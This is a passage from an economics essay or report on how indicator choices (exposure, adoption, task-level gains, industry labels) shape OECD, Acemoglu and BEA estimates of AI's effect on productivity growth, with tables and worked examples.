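| Scenario | Exposure | Adoption after ten years | Demand and movement of workers and capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low adoption | Language models alone | 23% | Fairly elastic demand, free movement |
| High adoption, expanded capabilities | Language models plus extra software | 40% | Fairly elastic demand, free movement |
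| High adoption, uneven gains | Language models plus extra software | 40% on average, higher in knowledge-intensive industries | Inelastic demand, no movement |

Forecast productivity gains over ten years range from 1–2% in farming, fishing and mining to 15–20% in ICT, finance and professional services. An industry can reach 15% if, for example, AI can speed up 80% of its tasks and 62.5% of its firms use it. Labour productivity in OECD countries has grown by only 1–1.5% a year, so even the lower half of the forecast would be noticeable.

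In 2025 the OECD's economists extended the method to the G7 countries. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* reports gains in labour productivity growth of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year in the countries most exposed to AI. In a policy brief, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues give the United States and Britain as examples and put the range for Italy and Japan at 0.2 to 0.8 points. The gains differ partly because the five most exposed industries (ICT services, telecoms, publishing and media, finance, and professional services) make up about a quarter of the American economy but only around 15% of the Italian and Japanese economies. Forecast adoption in 2034 also differs, at 30% to 60% of firms in the United States, Canada, Britain and Germany and 15% to 50% in France, Italy and Japan.

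The review article *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) puts the US gain from AI at 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points of TFP growth a year, with gains up to 50% smaller elsewhere in the G7.

The estimate rose again in 2026. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief calculated gains for 65 American industries and found that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth. An increase in adoption from 40% to 60% would explain the rise from 0.6, because the direct gain is proportional to adoption (0.6 × 60 ÷ 40 = 0.9). They also concluded that the Baumol effect would stay small if either demand were elastic enough or workers and capital could move freely.

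An abstract of this paper in the programme of the American Economic Association's *AI and Productivity* (2026) session gives the range as 0.3 to 0.9 points. It describes gains of 0.1 points in manual industries and up to 3 points in knowledge-intensive ones as totals for the decade, but they are probably yearly figures. An economy could hardly gain 9% in ten years, or 0.9 points a year, if its best industries gained only 3%. Even so, 3 points a year is about the most the formula can give, because an industry would gain 30% in a decade if AI could speed up every task and every firm used it.

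All these forecasts describe a one-off rise in the level of productivity, spread over ten years. Once every firm that will adopt AI has done so, AI stops adding to growth unless it improves or leads to new inventions. At the same session, Baily, Byrne and colleagues compared this kind of gain to that from the light bulb, which raised output per hour permanently but raised growth only while it was spreading. They argue that generative AI also resembles the electric dynamo and the microscope, which led to further inventions. The OECD's forecasts do not include such effects.

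The trade paper extends the forecast to OECD and G20 countries. In its central scenario, AI raises annual growth in real income per person by 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points, depending on the country. Differences in adoption explain more of the variation in labour productivity gains than differences in industry mix. Real income also depends on trade, because AI makes imports cheaper while competition from countries that use it pushes down export prices. In some Latin American and Central and Eastern European countries, up to half of the gain comes from cheaper imports. But when Filippucci and colleagues simulated a country that does not adopt AI while all others do, its real income did not necessarily rise much, because it lost export revenue to competitors with lower prices.

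## How far do the choices of indicator move the forecast?

In the online edition of his paper, Acemoglu (2024) forecasts that AI will raise American TFP by at most 0.66% over ten years. The OECD's 2024 forecast adds up to between 2.5% and 6% over the same period. Both forecasts use much the same formula, so most of the difference must come from their inputs.

The formula multiplies its inputs, so a 10% overestimate of any one of them, such as exposure, makes the forecast 10% too high. Errors in several inputs compound. If exposure, adoption and the task-level gain could each be 25% too low or 25% too high, the highest forecast would be 4.6 times the lowest.

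### Rerunning the three-industry economy

The invented economy from the last section gains 2.8% over ten years. The table shows how that total moves when an economist changes only one thing.

| Change to the calculation | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8% |
| Count only knowledge services | 2.2% |
| Use average adoption for every industry | 2.1% |
| Count the gain as a saving on labour, at 60% of costs | 1.7% |
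| Set the task-level gain at 15% instead of 30% | 1.4% |
| Set the task-level gain at 55% | 5.2% |
| Raise exposure by half in every industry | 4.2% |
| Ignore adoption | 10.2% |
| Treat knowledge services as wholly affected and the rest as unaffected | 9.0% |

Leaving out manufacturing and the rest of the economy lowers the forecast productivity gain by less than a quarter, although they make up 70% of GDP. Ignoring adoption has a much larger effect. It means assuming that every firm will use AI for every task it can speed up, which multiplies the forecast by 3.6.

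An economist working from a list of AI-dependent industries can easily make the mistake in the last row, which is to apply the 30% task-level gain to a whole industry. Knowledge services are 30% of GDP, but AI affects only 24% of the work in them (exposure of 0.6 × adoption of 0.4), which is 7.2% of GDP. Applying the gain to the whole industry gives a contribution of 9%, about four times the correct 2.2%.

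### From Acemoglu's forecast to the OECD's

The next table starts with Acemoglu's forecast and replaces his inputs with the OECD's one at a time, until it reaches the top of the OECD's 2024 range.

| Change | Multiplies the forecast by | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's forecast | | 0.66% |
| Task-level gain of 30% instead of 27% | 1.1 | 0.74% |
| Gain counted as TFP instead of a saving on labour | 1.9 | 1.4% |
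| Wider exposure, and a separate calculation for each industry | 1.8 | 2.5% |
| Adoption of 40% instead of 23% | 1.7 | 4.3% |
| Full weight for tasks that need extra software | 1.4 | 6.0% |

The two exposure rows are remainders, calculated as whatever is needed to reach the OECD's published totals after the other changes. Together they multiply the forecast by 2.5, more than any other input. The treatment of labour and capital has the next largest effect, followed by adoption. The size of the task-level gain, which the OECD's economists defend at length, accounts for hardly any of the gap because Acemoglu uses almost the same figure.

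Exposure alone could explain nearly all of the factor of 1.8. Filippucci and colleagues estimate that exposed tasks make up between 20% of the economy in India and 40% in Luxembourg. The American share is probably about a third, since the United States has large finance and professional services industries, and a third is 1.7 times Acemoglu's 20%. The extra gain from weighting industries by their sales would then explain little of the 1.8, so the OECD's forecasts may include less of that gain than the formula on its slides implies.

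A rival estimate also suggests that inputs affect the forecast more than method does. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel re-examined Acemoglu's assumptions and, according to Filippucci and colleagues, arrived at about 0.6 percentage points of TFP growth a year, the top of the OECD's 2024 range.

### Which tasks count as exposed

Acemoglu and the OECD both take their exposure ratings from Eloundou and her co-authors, but they use different versions. In Acemoglu's version, the language model GPT-4 rated the share of activity in each of 19,265 tasks that AI could affect as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. He treats ratings of 50% or below as zero. He prefers this version because its detail helps him identify the tasks that AI is less likely to affect.

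Filippucci and colleagues use human ratings of a shorter list of broader work activities. They consider GPT-4's ratings more detailed but less robust, because the results change somewhat with the prompt's wording.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* draws on the same research but classifies whole jobs. It counts a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities, and about 42% of current American jobs meet that threshold.

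Cutoffs like these can change the answer a lot. Suppose a job has five equally paid tasks, and AI could affect 25%, 50%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the activity in them. The average is 60%, so Penn Wharton's rule counts the whole job, while Acemoglu's rule counts only the last two tasks, or 40% of the job. If the first three shares were 0%, 25% and 25% instead, the average would fall to 45%. Penn Wharton's rule would then count none of the job, and Acemoglu's would still count 40%.

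The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) summarises the estimates Penn Wharton bases on its 42% exposure figure. AI affects roughly 10% of American GDP in the short run and 15% after two decades, and it saves about 25% of labour costs at first and perhaps 40% later. Multiplying the 42% by Acemoglu's assumption that AI is profitable for 23% of exposed tasks also gives about 10%. With Acemoglu's labour share, the short-run figures imply a TFP gain of 1.3%, twice his own estimate, and the wider definition of exposure accounts for the whole difference.

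Switching from the OECD's "baseline" exposure to its "expanded" exposure has a smaller effect than the names suggest, because the baseline already gives half weight to tasks that need extra software. The expanded measure gives them full weight. In the earlier example, the occupation with 20 tasks has an exposure of 35% on the baseline measure and 50% on the expanded one. Leaving out the tasks that need extra software would give 20%.

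Across countries, switching to the expanded measure raises the share of tasks exposed to AI from 20–40% to just over 30–60%. Filippucci and colleagues consider this measure a better guide to the whole decade, because the ratings describe language models as of 2023. Acemoglu leaves out the broadest measure because he thinks that level of exposure is unlikely in the near future. Companies have built a great deal of software on language models since 2023, which favours the OECD's choice.

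The OECD economists' slides report that alternative exposure measures are highly correlated across occupations. This suggests that the measures would broadly agree on which industries gain most, but their forecasts of the total gain could still differ widely. If one measure gave every occupation twice the exposure of another, the two would be perfectly correlated, but the forecasts would differ by a factor of two.

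The OECD's newer occupational measure could not directly replace the ratings, because the formula needs a share of tasks and the measure gives the gap between job requirements and AI capabilities. The OECD (2026) also notes that the measure covers robotics and machine vision as well as language systems, and that actual effects will depend on adoption, regulation and how organisations change.

### How many firms use AI, and how quickly others follow

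The estimated gains increase with the assumed speed of adoption. In the OECD's trade paper, they are about 50% higher on average than in the central scenario if AI spreads as mobile phones did, and about 40% lower if it spreads as electricity did.

The choice of survey is harder to assess, because forecasters start from today's adoption and extend it along an S-shaped curve. Filippucci and colleagues assume that adoption levels off at 80% of firms. The table shows the two European figures for 2024 extended along two such curves. On the medium curve, a country's adoption rises from 6% to 40% in ten years, and on the fast one it rises to 63%, as in their American example.

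| Adoption today | After ten years, medium curve | After ten years, fast curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (core business) | 26% | 51% |
| 14% (any use) | 58% | 73% |

The nearly fivefold difference between surveys today shrinks to about twofold on the medium curve and less than 1.5-fold on the fast one, because adoption slows as it nears the ceiling. The choice of survey therefore matters most in forecasts that assume slow adoption.

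In the trade paper, Filippucci and colleagues base the forecast gain on the rise in adoption, leaving out firms that already use AI because their gains may already have occurred. Most earlier forecasts, including the OECD's own, use the final level of adoption. For a country where adoption goes from 6% to 40%, using the final level would make the gain 18% larger. This change affects any comparison of the OECD's 2026 and 2024 figures.

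The choice of indicator matters more for countries without comparable surveys. The OECD's regression on income, internet use and similar factors estimates that 0.04% of Indian firms use AI, while several international surveys suggest a rate about 50% above the American one, or roughly 9.3%. On the medium curve, these starting points lead to adoption by about 0.5% and 49% of firms after ten years. Filippucci and colleagues calculate both cases for India and China but mostly discuss the high one, in which AI adds 0.4 to 1 percentage point to the two countries' yearly income growth across the scenarios. With the low figure, India's domestic gain would be close to zero.

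The same regression may also understate adoption in Latin America. An OECD-led survey of employers puts Mexico, Colombia and Costa Rica closer to the United States than the regression does. Filippucci and colleagues respond that the survey left out farming, counted any use over the past two years, and ran online, which favours firms that already use technology. These are good reasons to expect the survey to overstate adoption, but they don't show that the regression is right. The regression was estimated without Latin American survey data, and Filippucci and colleagues concede that the causes of adoption may differ in poorer countries.

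If every country adopted AI at American rates, labour productivity would grow by about 0.7 percentage points a year even in the countries that gain least, compared with 0.1 at their own projected adoption rates.

### The gain on each task

Judging by the standard errors in Filippucci and colleagues' appendix, the three precise estimates behind the OECD's 30% are for customer service, business consulting and email writing. Their average gain is 28%, or 32% if one converts the email result from time saved to extra output. The choice of unit therefore hardly affects the 30%, as long as one leaves out the less precise coding and professional writing studies. Using the 55% average of all seven converted results would raise the forecast by more than 80%.

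These studies cover different tasks, so precision is not a good reason to choose one estimate over another, as it would be if they all measured the same thing. A precise estimate for email writing does not show how much AI helps an auditor. Filippucci and colleagues also mention newer experiments in legal work, with gains between 34% and 140%, but do not include them in the average.

Acemoglu made a similar selection. He describes the coding experiment with the 56% time saving but leaves it out of his 27% average. Including it would raise the average to 37% and his forecast from 0.66% to about 0.9%.

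Economists disagree more about whether to count the gain as TFP or only as a saving on labour. Filippucci and colleagues acknowledge that under Acemoglu's reading, which counts it only as a labour saving, they would have to scale the gains down to about 60% of their size. This would lower the OECD's range from 0.25–0.6 points a year to 0.15–0.36.

A firm-level indicator offers a rough check. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs used studies of whole firms instead of single tasks, which found that workers' productivity grew by an average of about 2.6% more a year. If that lasted ten years, it would add up to 29%, close to the OECD's 30%. The match may be a coincidence, since firms that adopt AI early often differ from others in ways that also affect their growth.

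### Industry detail and American task scores

Forecasting by industry captures the extra gain from the most exposed industries adopting AI soonest, but it misses any similar gain within industries. Suppose half of the invented knowledge services industry has an exposure of 0.8 and adoption of 60%, and the other half has an exposure of 0.4 and adoption of 20%. The industry's averages are still 0.6 and 40%, but its gain rises from 7.2% to 8.4%, and the economy's from 2.8% to 3.2%. The OECD's trade paper uses 45 industries and its 2026 American forecast uses 65, so both probably miss some of the gain within industries.

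The trade paper also assumes that adoption rises by the same number of percentage points in every industry of a country. If 25% of firms in professional services use AI today and 5% in manufacturing, a rise of 30 points takes them to 55% and 35%. But if each industry followed the medium S-shaped curve, they would reach 68% and 36%, and the gap would widen from 20 points to 32. Filippucci and colleagues let gaps between countries widen in this way but, for simplicity, hold gaps between industries fixed. This probably makes the forecast too low, because it understates how much AI use concentrates in exposed industries.

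To apply American task scores abroad, the trade paper uses detailed data on occupations by industry for the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, Brazil and Costa Rica. For Japan, South Korea, India, Mexico and many others, it assigns each industry the exposure found in countries with similar incomes. The mix of local jobs can make a difference, as in construction, where exposure ranges from about 10% to 20% across countries because some employ more managers and clerks than others.

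Garg, Crosta and Baier (*Global Automation Atlas*, 2026) criticise cross-country studies that use the same task scores for every country. They had a language model rate 18,797 tasks separately for 124 countries, taking into account each country's institutions, skills and equipment. The share of exposed tasks ranged from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China, far wider than the twofold range in the OECD's figures. The two ranges are not directly comparable, because Garg and colleagues include far poorer countries and all kinds of automation, such as robots and ordinary software. AI is central to roughly 35% to 70% of the exposed tasks, depending on the country's income group.

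The atlas's scores would not necessarily improve the OECD's forecast. Poor equipment and scarce skills lower exposure in the atlas but lower adoption in the OECD's forecast, so multiplying the atlas's exposure by the OECD's adoption would count the same obstacles twice. American task scores are still a weakness where the work itself differs between countries, for example if bookkeepers work on paper in one country and on screens in another.

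### Do the indicators distort the forecast?

The OECD does not use its ranking of AI-intensive industries in its forecasts, so the ranking cannot distort them. Any distortion has to come from the exposure and adoption figures, or from how economists combine them with the task-level gain.

Some published figures differ legitimately because they answer different questions. In the invented economy, a government that wants to know how many people work in industries that rely on AI should look at knowledge services as a whole. One that wants to know how much work AI changes should use the 7.2% of GDP, plus smaller amounts elsewhere. Neither figure measures growth, so it would be wrong to present either as the gain from AI.

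Other differences are errors that better data could correct. Suppose an insurer's staff all write letters with AI, but the company does not use AI to price policies or settle claims. A survey of core business use may record it as a non-user, although AI has sped up much of its work. A rival that uses AI to price a single product counts as a full user, and the formula credits it with gains on every exposed task. The first error understates the gains and the second overstates them, and without data on how intensively firms use AI, nobody can tell which is larger. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* explains that the OECD chose core use as a deliberately conservative measure, to exclude firms that only occasionally draft an email with AI.

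Better indicators would not remove uncertainty about the future. Even if statisticians knew today's American adoption rate exactly, the OECD's projections for 2034 would still range from about 30% to 60% of firms, depending on whether AI spreads like electricity or like mobile phones. A survey of current use also cannot show how much AI will speed up tasks that no one has tested.

The OECD's 2024 range leaves out part of this uncertainty because all three main scenarios use the same task-level gain. Counting that gain as a saving on labour in the lowest scenario, and using a 55% gain in the highest, widens the range from 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to 0.15 to 1.1. The wider range still uses the OECD's figures for exposure and adoption.

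The table gives the likely direction of each choice in the OECD's forecasts.

| Choice | Likely effect on the forecast | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure ratings from 2023 | Too low | AI can speed up more tasks now |
| Equal rise in adoption across industries | Too low | Exposed industries probably adopt faster |
| Broad industries | Too low | Exposure and adoption also go together within industries |
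| Only core business use counts | Too low | Other use also saves time |
| Adopting firms use AI for all exposed tasks | Too high | Most firms use it for only some |
| Gain counted as TFP | Too high, if at all | Some freed equipment and space may stand idle |
| Task-level gain of 30% | Unknown | Tools have improved, but the experiments covered tasks that suit AI |
| Adoption speed of earlier technologies | Unknown | AI may spread faster or slower |
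| American task scores abroad | Unknown | Work differs between countries in both directions |

The charge of distortion is therefore partly right. The choice of indicators can double or halve a forecast, but the OECD's choices do not all move it in the same direction, and its economists give reasons for most of them. Its low scenario for the United States looks too low, because it combines 2023 exposure with adoption as slow as electricity's. The high scenario could be too high or too low.

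The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* accuses Acemoglu of claiming to cover all of AI's macroeconomic effects while excluding the most important ones, and it questions his inputs for the effects he includes. Acemoglu acknowledges that new tasks could raise productivity by more than the savings on existing ones, but he does not focus on them. He also says that applying the 23%, which comes from computer vision, to all kinds of AI is "not an innocuous step," but that he had no other source.

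The OECD's forecasts have similar gaps. Filippucci and colleagues say that new business models and new kinds of work could make the gains larger than they project, while manipulative algorithms and AI-enabled cyberattacks could make them smaller. They do not estimate either effect.

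## Have AI-intensive industries become more productive?

Firms have used language models for several years, and economists have begun to check whether productivity has risen in the industries that use AI most. They usually label some industries AI-intensive and compare their productivity growth with that of other industries. The choice of indicator matters here too, because it determines which industries get the label.

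The test can show whether AI use and productivity growth go together, but it cannot establish on its own that AI raised productivity, because AI-intensive industries already differed from others. Between 1998 and 2021, output grew by an average of 4.0% a year in the American industries that Highfill and Samuels label AI-intensive, and by 1.0% in the others. IT hardware added 0.38 percentage points a year to growth in the AI-intensive group and 0.06 points elsewhere. Graduates' pay also accounted for 26% of the value of output in these industries, compared with 12% elsewhere, as the same economists report in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (2026). If these industries were ahead in 2023, that may only reflect a lead they already had.

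### BEA's test

Highfill and Samuels therefore compare changes in growth. They use a production account that BEA compiles with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The account divides each industry's output growth into contributions from capital, labour, purchased inputs and TFP. If an insurer uses a free chatbot, or AI features bundled into software it already pays for, the account records no extra input, so any gain is counted in TFP. This makes TFP a sensible place to look for AI's effects, although it also includes every other measurement error.

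The AI labels come from Census Bureau surveys of employers. Highfill and Samuels count a firm as a user even if it only tested AI, and they don't count firms that answered "don't know". In 2022, 24.6% of firms gave that answer, nearly five times the 5.2% that reported any use. Consistent survey figures are available for only 19 broad sectors, so they rank these sectors and label the top quarter AI-intensive. In 2022 these were information, professional and technical services, real estate and leasing, company management (mostly head offices) and education. A sector could reach the top quarter with only about 7% of its firms using AI.

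The five sectors contain 11 of the 61 private industries in the account. Highfill and Samuels apply this equation to all 61:

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + β(Dₛ × Postₜ) + εᵢₜ

In this equation, yᵢₜ is an outcome such as TFP growth in industry i in year t, αᵢ is the industry's usual growth rate, and γₜ captures whatever affected all industries that year. Dₛ is 1 for industries in an AI-intensive sector and 0 for the rest, Postₜ is 1 in 2022 and 2023 and 0 before, and εᵢₜ is the error term. The coefficient of interest, β, measures how much AI-intensive industries' usual lead in growth over other industries increased after 2021.

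Four averages are enough to work out β. It is the change in the AI-intensive industries minus the change in the others:

| Average growth, % a year | AI-intensive, 1998–2021 | AI-intensive, 2022–23 | Others, 1998–2021 | Others, 2022–23 | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP | 0.75 | 2.01 | 0.47 | −0.41 | 2.15 |
| Labour productivity | 2.91 | 2.99 | 1.24 | 0.02 | 1.30 |
| Output | 4.03 | 5.29 | 1.00 | 2.97 | −0.72 |

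The TFP estimate of 2.15 points a year is large, and chance alone would produce a gap that size less than 1% of the time. But about two-fifths of the gap comes from a slowdown in the other industries. Almost all of the labour productivity gap comes from slower growth in the other industries, where it fell to almost nothing, while growth in the AI-intensive industries barely changed.

The estimate therefore assumes, as Highfill and Samuels state, that business cycles and other broad changes affect both groups alike. That is hard to accept for 2022 and 2023, when interest rates rose sharply and industries such as restaurants were probably still rehiring after the pandemic. In those years, labour added 0.94 points a year to output growth in the other industries, up from 0.07 points before. If new staff produced less at first, that would have lowered productivity there, regardless of any effect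 of AI on software companies.

The timing also raises doubts about how much of the growth AI caused. Highfill and Samuels start the AI period in 2022 because public interest in AI took off that year, but ChatGPT appeared at the end of November, so it can explain almost none of that year's growth. The size of the effect raises similar doubts. Suppose 15% of an industry's firms used AI, twice the threshold for counting as AI-intensive, and AI could speed up 60% of their tasks. With the OECD's task-level gain of 30%, the industry's TFP would rise by 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.15, or 2.7%, in total. BEA's estimate implies a rise of 4.3% in two years.

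Stiroh separated the makers of computers from their users, but Highfill and Samuels do not do this for AI because firms that develop AI usually sell many other things. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from producing AI rather than using it.

### One sector changes the result

Highfill and Samuels present a second estimate, which they describe as a different choice about when AI became pervasive. They rank sectors by AI use in 2018 instead of 2022, but still start the AI period in 2022. With the 2018 ranking, finance and insurance joins the AI-intensive group, education drops out, and the other four sectors stay.

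The table gives the difference between AI-intensive industries and the others after 2021, allowing for earlier trends. Asterisks mark statistical significance at the 5% level.

| Contribution to output growth, points a year | Labels from 2022 | Labels from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| TFP | +2.15* | +0.91 |
| Labour | −0.76* | −0.86* |
| Purchased inputs | −1.65* | −1.02 |
| Capital | −0.46 | −0.42 |
| Output (sum of the above) | −0.72 | −1.39 |

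With the 2018 labels, the TFP gain shrinks by more than half and has a margin of error of about 2 points either way, so it could easily be zero. A rough calculation from the two estimates implies that TFP growth in the four finance industries fell by nearly 3 points a year on average, unless growth in the single education industry also changed a great deal. Finance is in the top group of the OECD's AI ranking, so an economist who used the OECD's labels might well have found the weaker result.

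Neither year is clearly better. The AI used in 2022 is closer to the AI that people now care about, but thriving industries can afford to experiment, so growth may have led to AI use rather than the reverse. The 2018 labels avoid this problem because they predate the period, but only 3.4% of firms used AI then, and many of those probably used older tools such as machine vision. Highfill and Samuels list other choices they have yet to test, including the start year and whether to give large industries more weight.

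Under both sets of labels, AI-intensive industries added less labour than other industries. Highfill and Samuels see this as a sign that AI saves labour, although labour's contribution to growth in AI-intensive industries still rose slightly after 2021, from 0.74 to 0.86 percentage points a year. It rose much more in other industries. AI-intensive industries also relied less on new IT hardware, which Highfill and Samuels call a puzzle.

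With the 2022 labels, employment of under-25s relative to workers aged 25 to 44 grew 2.2 points a year faster in AI-intensive industries than the trend in other industries would predict. This runs against the common fear that AI replaces junior staff. Employment of workers without a degree also gained 1.3 points on that of workers with a bachelor's degree. Both the under-25s and the workers without a degree lost ground on hourly pay. Highfill and Samuels found no significant difference for workers over 45, and they do not treat any of these results as conclusive.

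### Slower price rises

If AI made an industry more productive, competition should hold down its prices. In their paper on costs and prices, Highfill and Samuels found that after 2021 output prices rose by 2.3% a year in AI-intensive industries and 5.6% in the others. After adjusting for earlier trends, the difference is 2.3 points a year with the 2022 labels and 2.4 with the 2018 labels, so the choice of labels changes this result much less than it changes the one for TFP.

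The production account can also explain why prices grew more slowly in AI-intensive industries, because an industry's output price rises by the contributions of its input prices minus its TFP growth. Faster TFP growth accounts for nearly all of the slower price growth with the 2022 labels, but less than two-fifths with the 2018 labels. With the 2018 labels, labour costs account for the largest part, adding 1.5 percentage points a year less to prices in AI-intensive industries than elsewhere.

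Those labour costs may have little to do with AI. Before 2022, pay for workers without a degree equalled 19% of the value of output in the other industries and 9% in the AI-intensive ones. After 2021, that pay's contribution to price growth in the other industries more than doubled, from 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points a year. A shortage of restaurant and warehouse workers after the pandemic could have caused this pattern on its own.

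Highfill and Samuels also report that labour's share of the value of output fell by 1.1 percentage points a year in AI-intensive industries relative to the others, while the shares of capital and materials rose. They do not claim that AI caused the price result or the shift away from labour.

### What drove growth from 2021 to 2024

BEA (2026) extended the account to 2024 in *Integrated BEA-BLS Industry-Level Production Account, 1997–2024* and reported that TFP grew faster in nine of the 11 AI-intensive industries than in the economy as a whole. This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because it compares growth rates rather than changes in those rates, and TFP in these industries was already growing faster on average before 2022. BEA also warns that the figures do not show causation.

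TFP growth in the whole economy did not speed up. It averaged 0.60% a year in 2021–24 and 0.66% in 1997–2021. GDP growth rose from 2.3% to 2.7% a year because labour contributed more than twice as much as before. The contributions of different sectors to TFP growth moved in opposite directions:

| Sector | 1997–2021, points a year | 2021–24, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.12 | 0.11 |
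| Finance, insurance, real estate and leasing | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Other services, including professional services, health and education | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Manufacturing | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Whole economy, including sectors not listed | 0.66 | 0.60 |

The information sector, which includes software and data processing companies, contributed slightly less than before. BEA classifies real estate as AI-intensive but cautions that its TFP may reflect inconsistent data, since statisticians value the output of owner-occupied homes by rents and the buildings by the cost of capital. BEA's AI-intensive group excludes all manufacturing, while the OECD's top AI group includes computer and electronics makers, which accounted for more than a quarter of American TFP growth between 1997 and 2024 with about 1.5% of value added. Including or excluding one such industry could determine whether AI-intensive industries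 as a group look more productive.

### More recent comparisons

American output per hour has recently grown faster than it did before the pandemic. It was 2.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to revised figures in BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Syverson, a University of Chicago economist writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, puts growth at about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and nearly 3% a year in the boom of 1995–2004.

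The pickup of about 0.9 points is at the top of the OECD's forecast range for AI's effect on American labour productivity, 0.4 to 0.9 points a year. But Syverson dates the start of the pickup to mid-2022, when AI investment was still small, and points out that Americans were then changing jobs and starting businesses more often than before the pandemic. He thinks AI is unlikely to have started the pickup alone, though it may be contributing now.

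Several economists have compared industries over this later period. Syverson used the share of firms in each sector that had adopted AI, weighted by employment. Çakır Melek and Miller of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City used the share of firms that reported using AI. *International comparisons show AI effect on productivity* (2026), by Davis of the Dallas Fed, used the exposure index by Felten, Raj and Seamans.

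| Comparison | Productivity measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Syverson | Change in each sector's contribution to national growth, 2019–25 against 2007–19 | Higher with more adoption, but chance could explain it |
| Kansas City Fed | Each industry's own growth, late 2023 to mid-2025 | 2 points a year higher for every 10 points of adoption; adoption explains 19% of the variation |
| Kansas City Fed | Change in each industry's contribution to national growth since 2010–19 | Adoption explains 3% of the variation |
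| Davis | Each sector's own growth since early 2024 | 3.7% a year in the three most exposed sectors, 1.7% elsewhere |

AI use is more closely linked to an industry's own productivity growth than to its contribution to national growth, because a small industry can use AI heavily and improve fast without much effect on the total. Retail, a large sector with low AI adoption, contributed much more to growth than before, and the link Syverson found is more than twice as strong without it. He admits that leaving retail out is risky, since there are few sectors and nothing is wrong with the retail figures. Çakır Melek and Miller also found that manufacturing's contribution had risen more than that of information, even though manufacturing used AI less.

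Davis also looked at the European Union, where he found no link overall between exposure and recent productivity growth. But the link was stronger in European countries where people use Anthropic's Claude more, and the United States fits the same pattern. This is better evidence than an American comparison alone, because each industry has the same exposure score in every country while the use of AI differs. Even so, countries that use Claude heavily may have other advantages, and use of one company's product is a rough measure of how much a country's firms use AI.

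Measuring adoption directly seems to change the European result. The OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026) cites a 31-country study by Bick and colleagues, which found that industries with more AI adoption had faster labour productivity growth in both Europe and the United States in 2022–24. The OECD also lists explanations other than AI for recent gains, including the faster uptake of digital tools during the pandemic and firms cutting staff they had kept on when demand was weak.

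Some of these links are too strong for AI to be the only cause. In a St. Louis Fed analysis reported by Quality Digest, industries that saved 1% more time with AI had productivity growth 2.7% faster, relative to their earlier trend. Workers who save 1% of their time can produce about 1% more in the same hours. If the rest of the gain is real, it must come from something else these industries have in common.

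Firms' stated reasons for using AI have not settled whether AI-intensive industries have become more productive. In its July 2026 paper *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, BEA compared early adopters' reasons with later outcomes in their industries, and the two did not consistently match, according to the trade news site TechInformed.

### Why gains might arrive late

Syverson warns that measured productivity can understate a new technology's effect in its early years, a pattern he calls the productivity J-curve. Suppose staff at the invented bank spend 25,000 of their 500,000 hours redesigning their work around AI, and value added falls in proportion, from €60 million to €57 million. Labour productivity drops from €120 to €114 an hour. The redesign has lasting value, but statisticians do not count it as investment, although they would count a new office. When the redesign later raises output,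 no recorded asset accounts for the increase, so measured TFP growth is too high.

Syverson, Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock found that the understatement could last more than a decade for earlier technologies. Jarmin cites evidence of such a pattern among American manufacturers that adopted AI in *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*.

The J-curve is a good reason not to conclude from weak productivity figures that AI has failed. But it is of little use as a test, because falling, flat and rising productivity can all fit some part of the curve. It is also hard to reconcile with BEA's baseline estimate, in which AI-intensive industries gain 2 points a year from the start.

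### The digital precedent

Economists faced the same problem with earlier digital technology. Anderton, Botelho and Reimers followed nearly 2.4 million firms in 13 European countries between 2000 and 2019. They classified sectors as digital if they were in the top group of the OECD's digital ranking. Firms in those sectors increased their TFP by around 4% a year in 2003–08, compared with 2% elsewhere. In 2007–12, during the financial and debt crises, TFP grew by 2% a year in the digital sectors and fell by 0.6% a year elsewhere.

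Anderton and colleagues measured digital investment directly and found a far smaller effect than the gain of at least 2 points a year that a comparison of industries would suggest. After allowing for firms' size, age, finances and distance from the leading firms in their industry, they found that a rise of one percentage point in the share of investment going to digital technology went with TFP growth only 0.02 points faster. If that holds for larger changes, a sector with a digital share ten points higher would gain 0.2 points a year, a tenth of the gap between the groups.

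Most of the gap must therefore have come from other differences between the sectors. The ranking may also have widened it, because the OECD's groups date from 2013–15, a decade after the comparison begins, and some industries may have become digital by then because they were growing.

Digital investment mainly helped firms that were already among the most productive in their industry, and did little for the rest. *Digitalisation and productivity* (2019), an OECD study by Gal, Nicoletti and colleagues, had found much the same for EU firms and suggested that digital technology might have widened productivity gaps between firms.

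### What happens inside firms

With data on individual firms, economists can compare AI users with non-users in the same industry, without having to decide which industries are AI-intensive. *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* (Calvino, Costa and Haerle, 2026) uses official surveys from 15 OECD countries, with results for 2017 to 2023. National experts ran the same OECD computer code on their own confidential data.

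AI users were generally more productive than other firms of similar size and age in the same industry. The advantage ranged from 7.7% in France to 31% in Belgium, and was greater among large firms. After Calvino and colleagues accounted for firms' skills and other technology, such as ICT specialists, staff training, fast broadband and cloud software, AI users had a significant advantage in only two of ten countries. Calvino and Fontanelli had found a similar pattern in 11 countries in *A portrait of AI adopters across countries* (2023).

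The most likely explanation is that firms that were already more digital and competitive adopted AI first. Calvino notes one exception, French firms that developed their own AI.

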